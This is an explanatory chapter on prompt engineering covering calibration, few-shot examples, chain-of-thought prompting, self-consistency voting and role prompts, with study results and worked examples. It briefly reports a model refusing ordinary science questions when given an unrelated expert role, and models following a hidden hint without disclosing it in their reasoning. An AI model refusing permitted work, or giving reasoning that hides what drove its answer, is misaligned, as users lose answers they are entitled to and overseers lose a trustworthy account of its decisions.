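Zhao and colleagues calibrated the model using its average results on three inputs without content. When the full-size GPT-3 sorted news articles into four topics with four examples, calibration raised its average accuracy from 61.0 to 85.9 percent and reduced the standard deviation across sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. Calibration did not improve fact recall with four examples, where accuracy was 62.0 percent before and 61.8 percent after.

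Calibration shifts a label's score by the same amount for every input, so it can't correct a bias that varies with the input. It also works only if the empty input is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two texts are identical, so the model leans towards saying that they match. Calibration would then correct for a bias that doesn't exist for real inputs.

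The method also requires the label probabilities. People who see only the written answer can instead balance the labels in their examples and try the examples in several orders to see whether the answer changes.

### Fixed form, less variety

Examples are very effective at setting the form of an answer. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 had to pick out the departure date in travel requests, and only an exact match counted. It got 4.0 percent right without examples and 97.9 percent with one. The example probably showed the model how to write the answer, since a single example can't have taught it what a date is. Examples can also make a model's answers less sensitive to the prompt's wording, as Errica and colleagues found when they added one per category.

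But a model may also copy parts of the examples that were meant to vary. When GPT-3 was shown four examples of completed facts, such as a person and a birthplace, 50.2 percent of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only 24.7 percent should have. It overused the last two answers most, which is consistent with recency bias.

If sample summaries happen to share a length or opening, the model can copy that too. Examples that differ in everything except the required features make it clearer which features matter.

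### How many examples are enough?

The number of examples a model needs depends on how much of the rule it must learn from them. Scores rose little beyond eight examples in Min and colleagues' tests, where the models had mostly learned the rule before seeing the prompt. Large models kept improving as Wei and colleagues added examples in the "foo" and "bar" test, which required them to learn the rule from the prompt.

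Too many examples can lower performance. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, call this over-prompting. They had seven models sort software requirements into functional ones, which state what a program must do, and non-functional ones, such as speed or security. They gave the models between 0 and 160 examples, chosen at random, by similarity of meaning, or by shared distinctive words. Choosing by shared words worked best for almost every model.

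On the larger of Tang and colleagues' two datasets, performance generally peaked at about 5 to 20 examples. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B then gradually declined, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. When the task had 12 categories instead of two, DeepSeek-V3 still improved notably between 120 and 160 examples. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models with long inputs kept improving up to hundreds of examples when there were many categories.

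The experiment can't fully separate the number of examples from their relevance. The program picks the most similar examples first, so a prompt with 160 examples contains many that have little to do with the input. The decline may come from those less relevant examples as much as from the length of the prompt. All seven models are now old, and the larger ones were the most stable.

Dikaios and colleagues found no single best number of examples either. Llama 3.1 8B did best with one example on each of their three tests. On the three-way test, Phi-4-mini put all its answers in one category with one to five examples, but with 15 it reached 80.7 percent accuracy, almost the same as the much larger Gemma 2 9B.

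### Correct examples that hurt

Even a small set of correct examples can mislead a model if they differ from the inputs it will receive. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* with 32 labelled film-review sentences. They edited sentences to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match, so the edited examples were still correct. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say…", with the label "negative". As a control, they replaced the sentences with irrelevant facts such as "The sun rises in the east". The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews, averaged over 100 runs.

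| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | Edited examples | Irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Correct examples of the wrong kind hurt the smaller models more than sentences that had nothing to do with films. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model uses examples as evidence about how to read the input, much as in Bayesian inference. If most of the examples contain a reversal such as "can't say", the model may also reverse the meaning of sentences that contain no reversal.

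The edited examples' influence depends on how much weight the model gives them. If 28 of the 32 examples are edited and all count equally, the edited ones make up 87.5 percent of the evidence. If each of the four ordinary examples counts three times as much, the edited share falls to 28 / (28 + 12), or 70 percent. Larger models attended more to the ordinary examples when these came first in the prompt, which may explain why the edited examples influenced them less.

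Recency bias can't be assumed for every model, because the position of examples affected models differently. With 28 edited examples, Llama 2 7B scored 70.1 percent when they came first and 58.1 percent when they came last. Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.2 percent with them first and 92.8 percent with them last.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on edited reviews. Qwen3.5 9B got 84.5 percent right without examples, 46.1 percent with ordinary examples, and 93.9 percent with edited ones. This supports their explanation, since the examples that lowered accuracy on one kind of input raised it on the other. Ordinary examples can therefore reduce accuracy when the inputs are unusual.

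But a mismatch between examples and inputs can't be the whole cause. On the edited reviews, Qwen3.5 2B fell from 58.2 percent without examples to 15.8 percent with edited examples, even though those matched the inputs. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so the model must have picked up the wrong rule from the examples.

### Worked solutions and reasoning models

For hard problems, an example can include the reasoning that leads to the answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, found that such examples made reasoning models less accurate. They tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond. For each question, a program found similar problems in a large collection with high-quality solutions. One worked example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points on AIME and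 1 to 5 points on GPQA. Three examples lowered it by up to 35 points on AIME and 4 to 8 on GPQA. DeepSeek had already stopped using examples when it evaluated its own reasoning model, R1, because of similar concerns.

Wang and colleagues propose two causes. One is that a model mistakes a similar problem for the same problem and copies its steps. In their illustration, the example problem arranges the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers, and its solution splits the digits into groups that each add up to about 18. The target problem uses the same digits to form eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in even positions.

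This illustration is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest, because the step is correct, even though the model may have copied it without justifying it. For divisibility by 11, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. They add up to 36, so their difference is even, and it can't exceed 16. The difference must therefore be zero, which makes each sum 18.

The other proposed cause is that the model fails to carry over the useful part of a solution. In this case, the example problem forbids choosing two neighbouring items, and its solution lists every forbidden pair. The target problem has 16 chairs in a row and forbids only sitting with neighbours on both sides, which rules out three people in a row. The model borrowed the rule about pairs when it should have borrowed the method of listing what is forbidden. With eight people, the pair rule allows 9 sets of chairs, while the correct rule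 allows 2,907.

Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve, removes the example before the model solves the target problem. The model first compares the example problem with the target problem and notes how they differ. It then reads the example's solution and writes down which methods could carry over. Finally, it solves the target problem using only those notes. An extended version has the model suggest improvements to its reasoning, check them and apply them. The table compares both versions with answering directly and with majority votes over 3 or 32 direct answers.

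| Test and model | Direct | Insight-to-Solve | Extended version | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-Distill 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME, R1-Distill 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 44.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill 7B | 51.3 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 53.1 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill 14B | 59.5 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
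| GPQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 39.0 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 40.1 | 41.9 |

The method turns a loss into a gain, but it uses more computation than a direct answer. Wang and colleagues count the basic version as comparable in computation to a vote of 3, and the extended version as roughly comparable to a vote of 32. The basic version beats the vote of 3 every time, though by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on GPQA. The vote of 32, which needs no examples, beats the extended version in four of the six rows. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by more than three points.

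### When do examples still help?

Examples still improve some recent models when the task is neither trivial nor very hard for them. Qiu and colleagues also tested models on logic puzzles, both without examples and with eight ordinary examples that included worked reasoning. The table shows the accuracy in each case.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 63.7 → 78.6 | 59.5 → 69.3 | 45.5 → 44.7 |
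| Gemma 4 4B | 82.3 → 95.5 | 65.5 → 85.2 | 61.5 → 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.2 → 97.9 | 83.8 → 86.9 | 73.3 → 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.5 → 98.0 | 89.0 → 92.1 | 82.0 → 87.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.0 → 97.3 | 90.2 → 91.5 | 87.3 → 85.9 |

The gains are largest for small models on easy and medium puzzles. On hard puzzles, three of the five models did slightly worse with examples. Qiu and colleagues turned off reasoning in the Qwen3.5 models, which may be why worked solutions helped in their study but hurt in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A model that already reasons at length has less to gain from a worked solution. Neither study includes the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

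A more capable model still lacks a particular company's definitions of its categories. Tang and colleagues found a related effect when they relabelled one of their datasets to follow the latest industry standard: all seven models then reached their best results with fewer examples, perhaps because the new labels were closer to what they had learned in training. Examples should therefore help most with definitions that a model could not have learned. If a company treats every electrical fault as urgent but a missing £300 order as routine, a few borderline complaints from its own records, balanced between the two labels, can show the model how the company separates them. The company can test whether the examples help by running the prompt with and without them on complaints its staff have already sorted.

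## What does asking for step-by-step reasoning change?

A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write its working before its answer. Suppose a customer ordered three kettles at £24 each and paid £6 for delivery. One arrived cracked, and the company refunds the item plus its share of the delivery charge. If the prompt asks only for the amount, the model has to write "£26" straight away. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it can write "Delivery share: 6 / 3 = £2" before it adds 24 and 2.

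### How written steps affect the answer

To produce each token, the model runs the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't solve it in one pass. But once the model has written an intermediate result such as "£2", that result is part of its input, and the next pass can start from it. Ten written steps give the model at least ten consecutive passes instead of one.

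The model also builds on the steps it has already written. If it writes "6 / 3 = £3", the likely continuation is "24 + 3 = £27", which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. If it writes its answer first, it can build its explanation around that answer instead. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B had to work out how much water was in a mixture of two drinks. It began with "16 liters", reached the correct figure of 15 during its explanation, and then argued for 16 again.

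The reasoning has to come before the answer because an answer can't depend on text that comes after it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by having models write the reasoning after the answer. The models did about as well as with no reasoning at all, so the benefit doesn't come merely from examples that remind a model of relevant knowledge. Having the models write a row of dots instead of reasoning didn't help either, which suggests that extra tokens helped these models only when they contained usable intermediate results.

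Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how individual steps commit a model to an answer. They cut off a finished solution after each step and had the model complete it 50 times from there. The share of completions that reach the original answer shows how strongly the text so far determines that answer. In one geometry problem, a single step that questioned the position of a point raised this share from about 52 to 94 percent.

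Most wrong answers also developed during the solution. With reasoning mode off, only 1 to 3 percent of small Qwen3 models' wrong solutions were heading for the wrong final answer from the start. In about half, a single step accounted for most of the shift towards that answer.

### The two original forms

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting as a kind of few-shot prompting. They wrote eight example maths problems with the working included, and the model imitated the format. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

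A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". For each question, they used one prompt to draw out the reasoning and a second that repeated the question and reasoning, then added words such as "Therefore, the answer is". The table shows an InstructGPT model's accuracy on two sets of maths word problems.

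| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples without reasoning | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The examples without reasoning helped far less than the single sentence. For the much larger PaLM, adding reasoning to the examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9 to 56.9 percent.

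Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped mainly with problems that need several steps. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. Some of the other gains came from the way Kojima and colleagues extracted the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. When they extracted the answer with just the words "The answer is", accuracy was 54.3 percent without reasoning and 52.3 percent with it. The gains on the two maths collections were almost the same with either wording.

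### Do newer models need to be asked?

Many later models write out steps for a maths problem without being asked, because their training data contains many worked solutions. Pushkin and colleagues therefore compared the original forms again, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mathstral specialises in mathematics, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are general models, of which Qwen2.5 is strong at reasoning. They also tried a softer kind of guidance. They had each model solve other problems after the prompt "Let's think step by step", then used its solutions as examples if the final answer was right. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

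| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Eight examples from the dataset | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Eight examples by the model itself | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

The one-sentence request still added 14 points for Llama, which sometimes answers before it reasons, but only about 2 for the other two models. Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 11 points. Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example shows the model how to reason but also leads it to copy an unfamiliar style and format. A model that already reasons well gains little from the guidance but is still distracted. Using the model's own solutions as examples distracts it less because they are already in its style.

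The evidence for this is strong for Mathstral and weaker for Qwen. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen reached at most 83.4 percent with dataset examples, but their results include 87.6 percent with four examples, only a point below its score with the question alone. They also tested only small models on one set of school problems.

Their results include another case in which a scoring method created a large effect. When a program searched for the answer in the dataset's own format, Qwen scored 3.0 percent with one example and 81.1 percent with 16. The additional examples had taught Qwen the format rather than how to solve the problems. When a second prompt asked the model to state its final answer as a number, the same one-example solutions scored 86.9 percent.

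The phrasing of a request for reasoning seems to matter little in recent models. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared five kinds of reasoning prompt on questions about bird flu, including one modelled on medical diagnosis and one on Bayesian inference. The answers scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity of meaning with every prompt and both models. Similarity scores can miss a negation, so the answers were broadly alike, but their conclusions may not always have matched.

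### The Wharton test

Most studies of chain-of-thought prompting ask each question only once, so they can't show whether a model would give the same answer again. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a June 2025 Wharton School report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, repeated each of the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", another said "Think step by step", and the third contained only the question.

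They calculated average accuracy over all 25 runs. As stricter measures, they also calculated the share of questions that a model got right in at least 51 percent of runs (13 of 25), at least 90 percent (23 of 25), and all 25.

Five of the models had no special training in reasoning: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Asking them for steps generally raised their average accuracy compared with direct answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, at 13.5 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7 and GPT-4o mini gained 4.4, which could be due to chance. But the share of questions answered correctly all 25 times fell significantly for Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the largest drop, at 17.2 points. That share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and didn't change significantly for GPT-4o.

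The three reasoning models gained little because they already reason before answering. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the stricter measures, o4-mini gained 5.6 points at the 51 percent threshold, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 7.1 points at 90 percent and 13.1 at 100 percent. Meincke and colleagues found no other notable changes.

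The request also made the models slower. Those without trained reasoning took 35 to 600 percent longer than when they answered directly, or about 5 to 15 seconds. The reasoning models took 20 to 80 percent longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds.

The gains look larger than most users would have seen, because the baseline prompt forbids reasoning. Many of the models wrote some reasoning even when given only the question, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking these models for steps had little effect. Part of the 13.5-point gain therefore comes from the baseline doing worse when models are told not to reason. All eight models are now old, but the method of repeating each question remains useful for testing newer ones.

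### How can accuracy and variability both rise?

Step-by-step reasoning can improve a model's results on hard questions while making it slightly less reliable on easy ones. On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model that answers directly always gets the same 40 right and the other 60 wrong. When it reasons first, it gets each of the 40 easy questions right with probability 0.97, because it occasionally slips, and each of the 60 hard ones with probability 0.25. The table shows the expected results over 25 runs.

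| Measure | Direct answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40% | 54% |
| Questions right in at least 13 runs | 40 | 40 |
| Questions right in at least 23 runs | 40 | 38 |
| Questions right in all 25 runs | 40 | 19 |

The average rises because the hard questions contribute 60 × 0.25 = 15 correct answers per run, while slips on the easy ones remove only 1.2. The last row falls by half because, with a 3 percent slip rate, the chance of 25 correct answers in a row is only 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47.

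Step-by-step reasoning gives a model more chances to slip because it adds many random choices. A direct answer to a multiple-choice question may depend on a single random choice, and if the model gives "B" a probability of 0.999, it will nearly always write "B". A reasoned answer comes after hundreds of these choices, and an unlucky one early on can cause errors in the rest of the solution.

The best measure depends on the use. Someone who asks one hard question wants the highest average. A company that processes the same kind of refund thousands of times may prefer a model that makes predictable mistakes, since staff can learn which cases to check.

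### Prompted and trained reasoning

Reasoning doesn't have to make answers less consistent. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Each model answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without. The researchers estimated how often each model would get each question right, then counted the questions it would probably get right in at least a given share of runs. With a low share, such as one run in eight, the count shows how many answers the model can find at all, and with a high share, such as seven in eight, it shows how many the model can find reliably.

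In three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, a chain-of-thought prompt raised the count at low shares but lowered it at high ones. The models tried a wider variety of answers, so they were more likely to give the right one at least once but less likely to repeat it. In GPT-4.1, the prompt raised the count modestly at both low and high shares. Models with trained reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also improved at both when their reasoning was on.

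More varied answers can't explain that last result, because variety alone wouldn't make a model right more reliably. Calderon and colleagues argue that trained reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't produce directly. They counted a fact as stored if the model could continue the original Wikipedia passage from just before the answer. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that the models otherwise missed, but less than 20 percent of the facts they had failed to store.

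Training models to reason may therefore make them reliable in a way that prompting can't. However, the Gemma models are also smaller than the others and were trained on different data, and Calderon and colleagues call the pattern suggestive rather than conclusive. A cleaner test would compare prompted and trained reasoning in otherwise identical models.

Du and colleagues found a similar benefit in one small model whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. With the mode off, 24 percent of its solutions were likely at every step to end correctly, compared with 61 percent with it on. Their conclusion that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins is too strong, because their estimates come from completions that still contained the remaining reasoning. A high value at the first step therefore shows that the reasoning will probably succeed, not that the model could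 do without it. They also left out the longest 19 percent of the solutions with reasoning, which may have been for the hardest problems.

### Telling a model not to reason

A developer may want only the answer, to save time or because software has to read it. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested how well models stop reasoning in their visible output. They gave six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended maths problems. They ran the models with thinking on, with thinking off, with thinking off plus a request to reason step by step, and with three increasingly strong ways of preventing reasoning. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the visible output contained a step of inference, rather than just a phrase such as "The answer is". It agreed with five human annotators 98.8 percent of the time.

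The table shows the share of responses with visible reasoning when thinking mode was off, with and without the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

| Type of question | Thinking off | Strict instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Lei and colleagues call the persistence of visible reasoning "thinking inertia". The instruction almost eliminated visible reasoning on yes-or-no questions, but most open-ended responses still included it. In the five models whose thinking can be switched off completely, the instruction raised the share of open-ended responses containing only an answer from almost zero to about 40 percent and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions hardly changed.

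Another test, on four models, prefilled the response with "The answer is" and an opening bracket. Accuracy on open-ended problems, judged by the first answer in the bracket, fell from 83.8 percent with thinking off to 32.8 percent with the prefill, because the models had to answer before they could write out any working.

The open-ended problems were all mathematical, so the type of answer and the amount of calculation changed together. Lei and colleagues partly separated the two by giving Qwen3 32B, with thinking off, the same numerical questions in different forms. Visible reasoning appeared in 37 percent of responses when the model only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87 percent when it chose from a list, and 90 percent when it had to produce the number. This shows that the form of the question itself has an effect. Accuracy is harder to compare between forms because a guess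 has a 50 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question.

These tests cover only the visible text. A model that writes a bare answer may still have reasoned in a hidden channel or within its layers, so a short response doesn't guarantee that the model used little computation. If a task needs calculation and the software needs a single value, it is usually safer to let the model reason and then have the program extract the final answer, as Kojima and colleagues did by using a second prompt.

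### Voting over several runs

Because separate runs can take different paths to an answer, a user can compare them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method with four steps:

1. Write a prompt that makes the model reason and then state its final answer in a recognisable form.
2. Run the prompt m times with sampling, so that the reasoning can differ.
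3. Extract the final answer from each run and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, if aᵢ is the answer from run i, the method returns

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) counts 1 if run i gave answer a and 0 otherwise, and argmax picks the answer with the highest count. If five runs of the refund problem give £26, £27, £26, £74 and £26, the result is £26.

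With 40 runs per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to runs with a higher length-adjusted probability. This gave 74.1 percent, no better than counting every run equally, because the model assigned almost the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

The method rests on the idea that different correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes scatter. When there are only two possible answers, mistakes have nowhere to scatter. Suppose each run is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over five runs is right if at least three of them are:

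P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6, this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68. For p = 0.4, it is 0.32. The table also shows the result for 25 runs and, in the last column, the chance that two separate votes on the same question agree.

| Runs per vote | Right if p = 0.6 | Right if p = 0.4 | Two votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 74% |

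The last column is the same for both values of p. Voting makes the model's most common answer more stable, whether that answer is right or wrong. A user who sees the same result every time can't tell from this consistency whether it is right.

The formula applies to a single question, not to a model's average accuracy. If a model always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong, voting leaves its accuracy at 60 percent.

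With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the runs. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 on each run and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, a vote over many runs will almost certainly be right, but if a single wrong answer has 0.5, the vote will almost certainly be wrong.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, using 64 runs per question with two small, older models. Compared with a single run, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7 percent for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains on the other questions outweighed the losses.

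Voting can lower the chance of a correct answer only when that chance is already below one half, so the harm is mostly limited to losing occasional correct answers to questions the model usually gets wrong. The more serious problem is that you can't tell from agreement between runs which questions these are. Even on the questions where Qwen's runs agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time.

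A trained reasoning mode makes a model's wrong answers agree more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models eight times per question with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights stayed the same. For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match. If a model gives five wrong answers and four are the same, this probability is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. On a set of 500 maths problems, turning reasoning on raised the average from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The average rose for both models on all five tests.

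Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions they got right in fewer than half of the runs fell from 37 to 14 percent. On the maths problems, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. Unanimous runs are therefore weaker evidence that a reasoning model is correct than the original idea of scattered mistakes suggests, although the model is right more often to begin with.

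A further check can replace a wrong majority answer, but it can also replace a right one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls these rescues and regressions and counts both. It finds that picking another answer from among the existing runs often fails because none of those runs is correct. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and found none reliably better than a plain count.

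Voting also requires answers that a program can match. It works for a refund amount or a category, but two good summaries of a complaint will rarely be identical.

### Does the reasoning show why the model gave its answer?

The steps a model writes are often sound, but they don't necessarily show what determined its answer. When Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions with correct answers, the reasoning was valid in all but two. But earlier studies cited by Du and colleagues placed a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and found that models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

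The text doesn't reliably show which steps mattered either. In the geometry problem where one step raised the probability of the final answer to 94 percent, an almost identical earlier sentence about a possible error had no effect. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the influential steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline, but all fell well short of the accuracy the measurements would allow. A reader can use the steps to check the arithmetic of a refund, but not to establish what led the model to its answer.

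## Can a prompt set the style of the output?

A small shop might want its replies to complaints to sound like its owner, regardless of their content. To steer a model toward that style, the prompt can describe the style, assign the model a role, include a sample of the owner's writing, or supply the first words of the reply.

### Four ways to set a voice

Suppose a model has to tell a customer that a £24 refund for a cracked kettle will arrive by Friday. The replies in this table are invented, but they show what each technique tends to do.

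| Technique | What the developer supplies | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the facts | Thank you for reaching out. We have processed your £24 refund, ensuring it reaches you by Friday. |
| Description | "Use short, plain, friendly sentences." | We're sorry your kettle arrived cracked. You'll have your £24 back by Friday. |
| Role | "You are the shop's solicitor." | We acknowledge your complaint. The shop will refund £24 by Friday, without admission of liability. |
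| Sample | An old email: "Hi Sam, well that's rubbish! New toaster's in the post. Shout if it's not there Monday. Jo" | Hi Priya, well that's no good! £24's on its way. Shout if it's not there Friday. Jo |
| Opening words | "Bad news about the kettle, good news about the money:" | Bad news about the kettle, good news about the money: you'll have your £24 by Friday. |

A description of the style relies on what the model has learned about words such as "plain" and "friendly". It makes short words and contractions more likely, but it leaves the details to the model, so "friendly" output may include exclamation marks.

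Giving the model a role raises the scores of words it associates with that kind of writer. The user doesn't have to list the features of the style, but the role can also add unwanted content. For example, a model told to write as a solicitor may add a disclaimer the user didn't ask for.

With a writing sample, the model can draw on the writer's words and punctuation through attention, including habits the user has never noticed. It may also copy too much from the sample, such as the phrase "Shout if it's not there". The prompt itself can act as a sample. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that removing markdown (the notation for headings, lists and bold text) from a prompt can reduce markdown in the output.

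Supplying the opening words, or prefilling, takes the choice of the first tokens away from the model. Suppose a model opens formally 95 percent of the time and casually 5 percent of the time. After a formal opening, the rest of the reply is casual in 2 percent of cases, and after a casual opening in 90 percent. The chance that the rest is casual is then

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.064

If the developer supplies a casual opening, the chance of casual output is 0.90. The model could already write casually, but it rarely began that way on its own.

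### What does an expert role add?

People often assign a role such as "You are a world-class expert in physics", hoping for better answers as well as a different voice. *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), tested this on six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, which have ten options each. Of the 12 prompts, eight assigned different expert roles, three assigned the role of a layperson, a young child or a toddler, and one added no role. Each model answered each question 25 times per prompt.

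On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert role. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with five expert roles, including a gain of 8.9 points with the engineer role.

The only significant gain on GPQA Diamond came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which raised accuracy by 9.8 points. With 11 roles, six models and two tests, there are up to 132 comparisons with the baseline. Even if roles had no effect, about three would show a significant gain by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so a single gain is weak evidence that a role helps.

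Roles could also hurt performance. All three low-knowledge roles made o4-mini less accurate on GPQA Diamond. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given an expert role from an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

Every prompt, including the baseline, came with a system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The test therefore compares a specific expert with a generally intelligent assistant, and it could have missed a benefit that both share.

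A role can change the voice of the output without adding knowledge. The model has learned many voices, and a role makes one of them more likely, but the facts the model can recall are already in its weights. A role would improve a factual answer only if it made the right answer more likely. A physicist role could do this, since physicists' writing contains more correct physics than most text does. But post-training already rewards correct answers without any role, which probably leaves little to gain. A role can also make answers less accurate, since a model playing a toddler convincingly would get physics wrong.

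Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the report, told Knowledge at Wharton that roles matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out, but are still "immensely useful" for shaping the kind of response a model gives. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* gives the example of a compliance officer and a sales executive, who would point out different risks and opportunities. A role can therefore improve an open-ended answer by affecting what information the model includes, which a multiple-choice test can't detect.

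A role may even reduce accuracy. Search Engine Journal describes a 2026 study in which roles improved tone the most in the models most optimised to follow instructions, but also reduced those models' factual accuracy the most. Basil and colleagues found nine significant drops in accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Leaving the role out is safer for factual questions.

### Does a sample override the model's own style?

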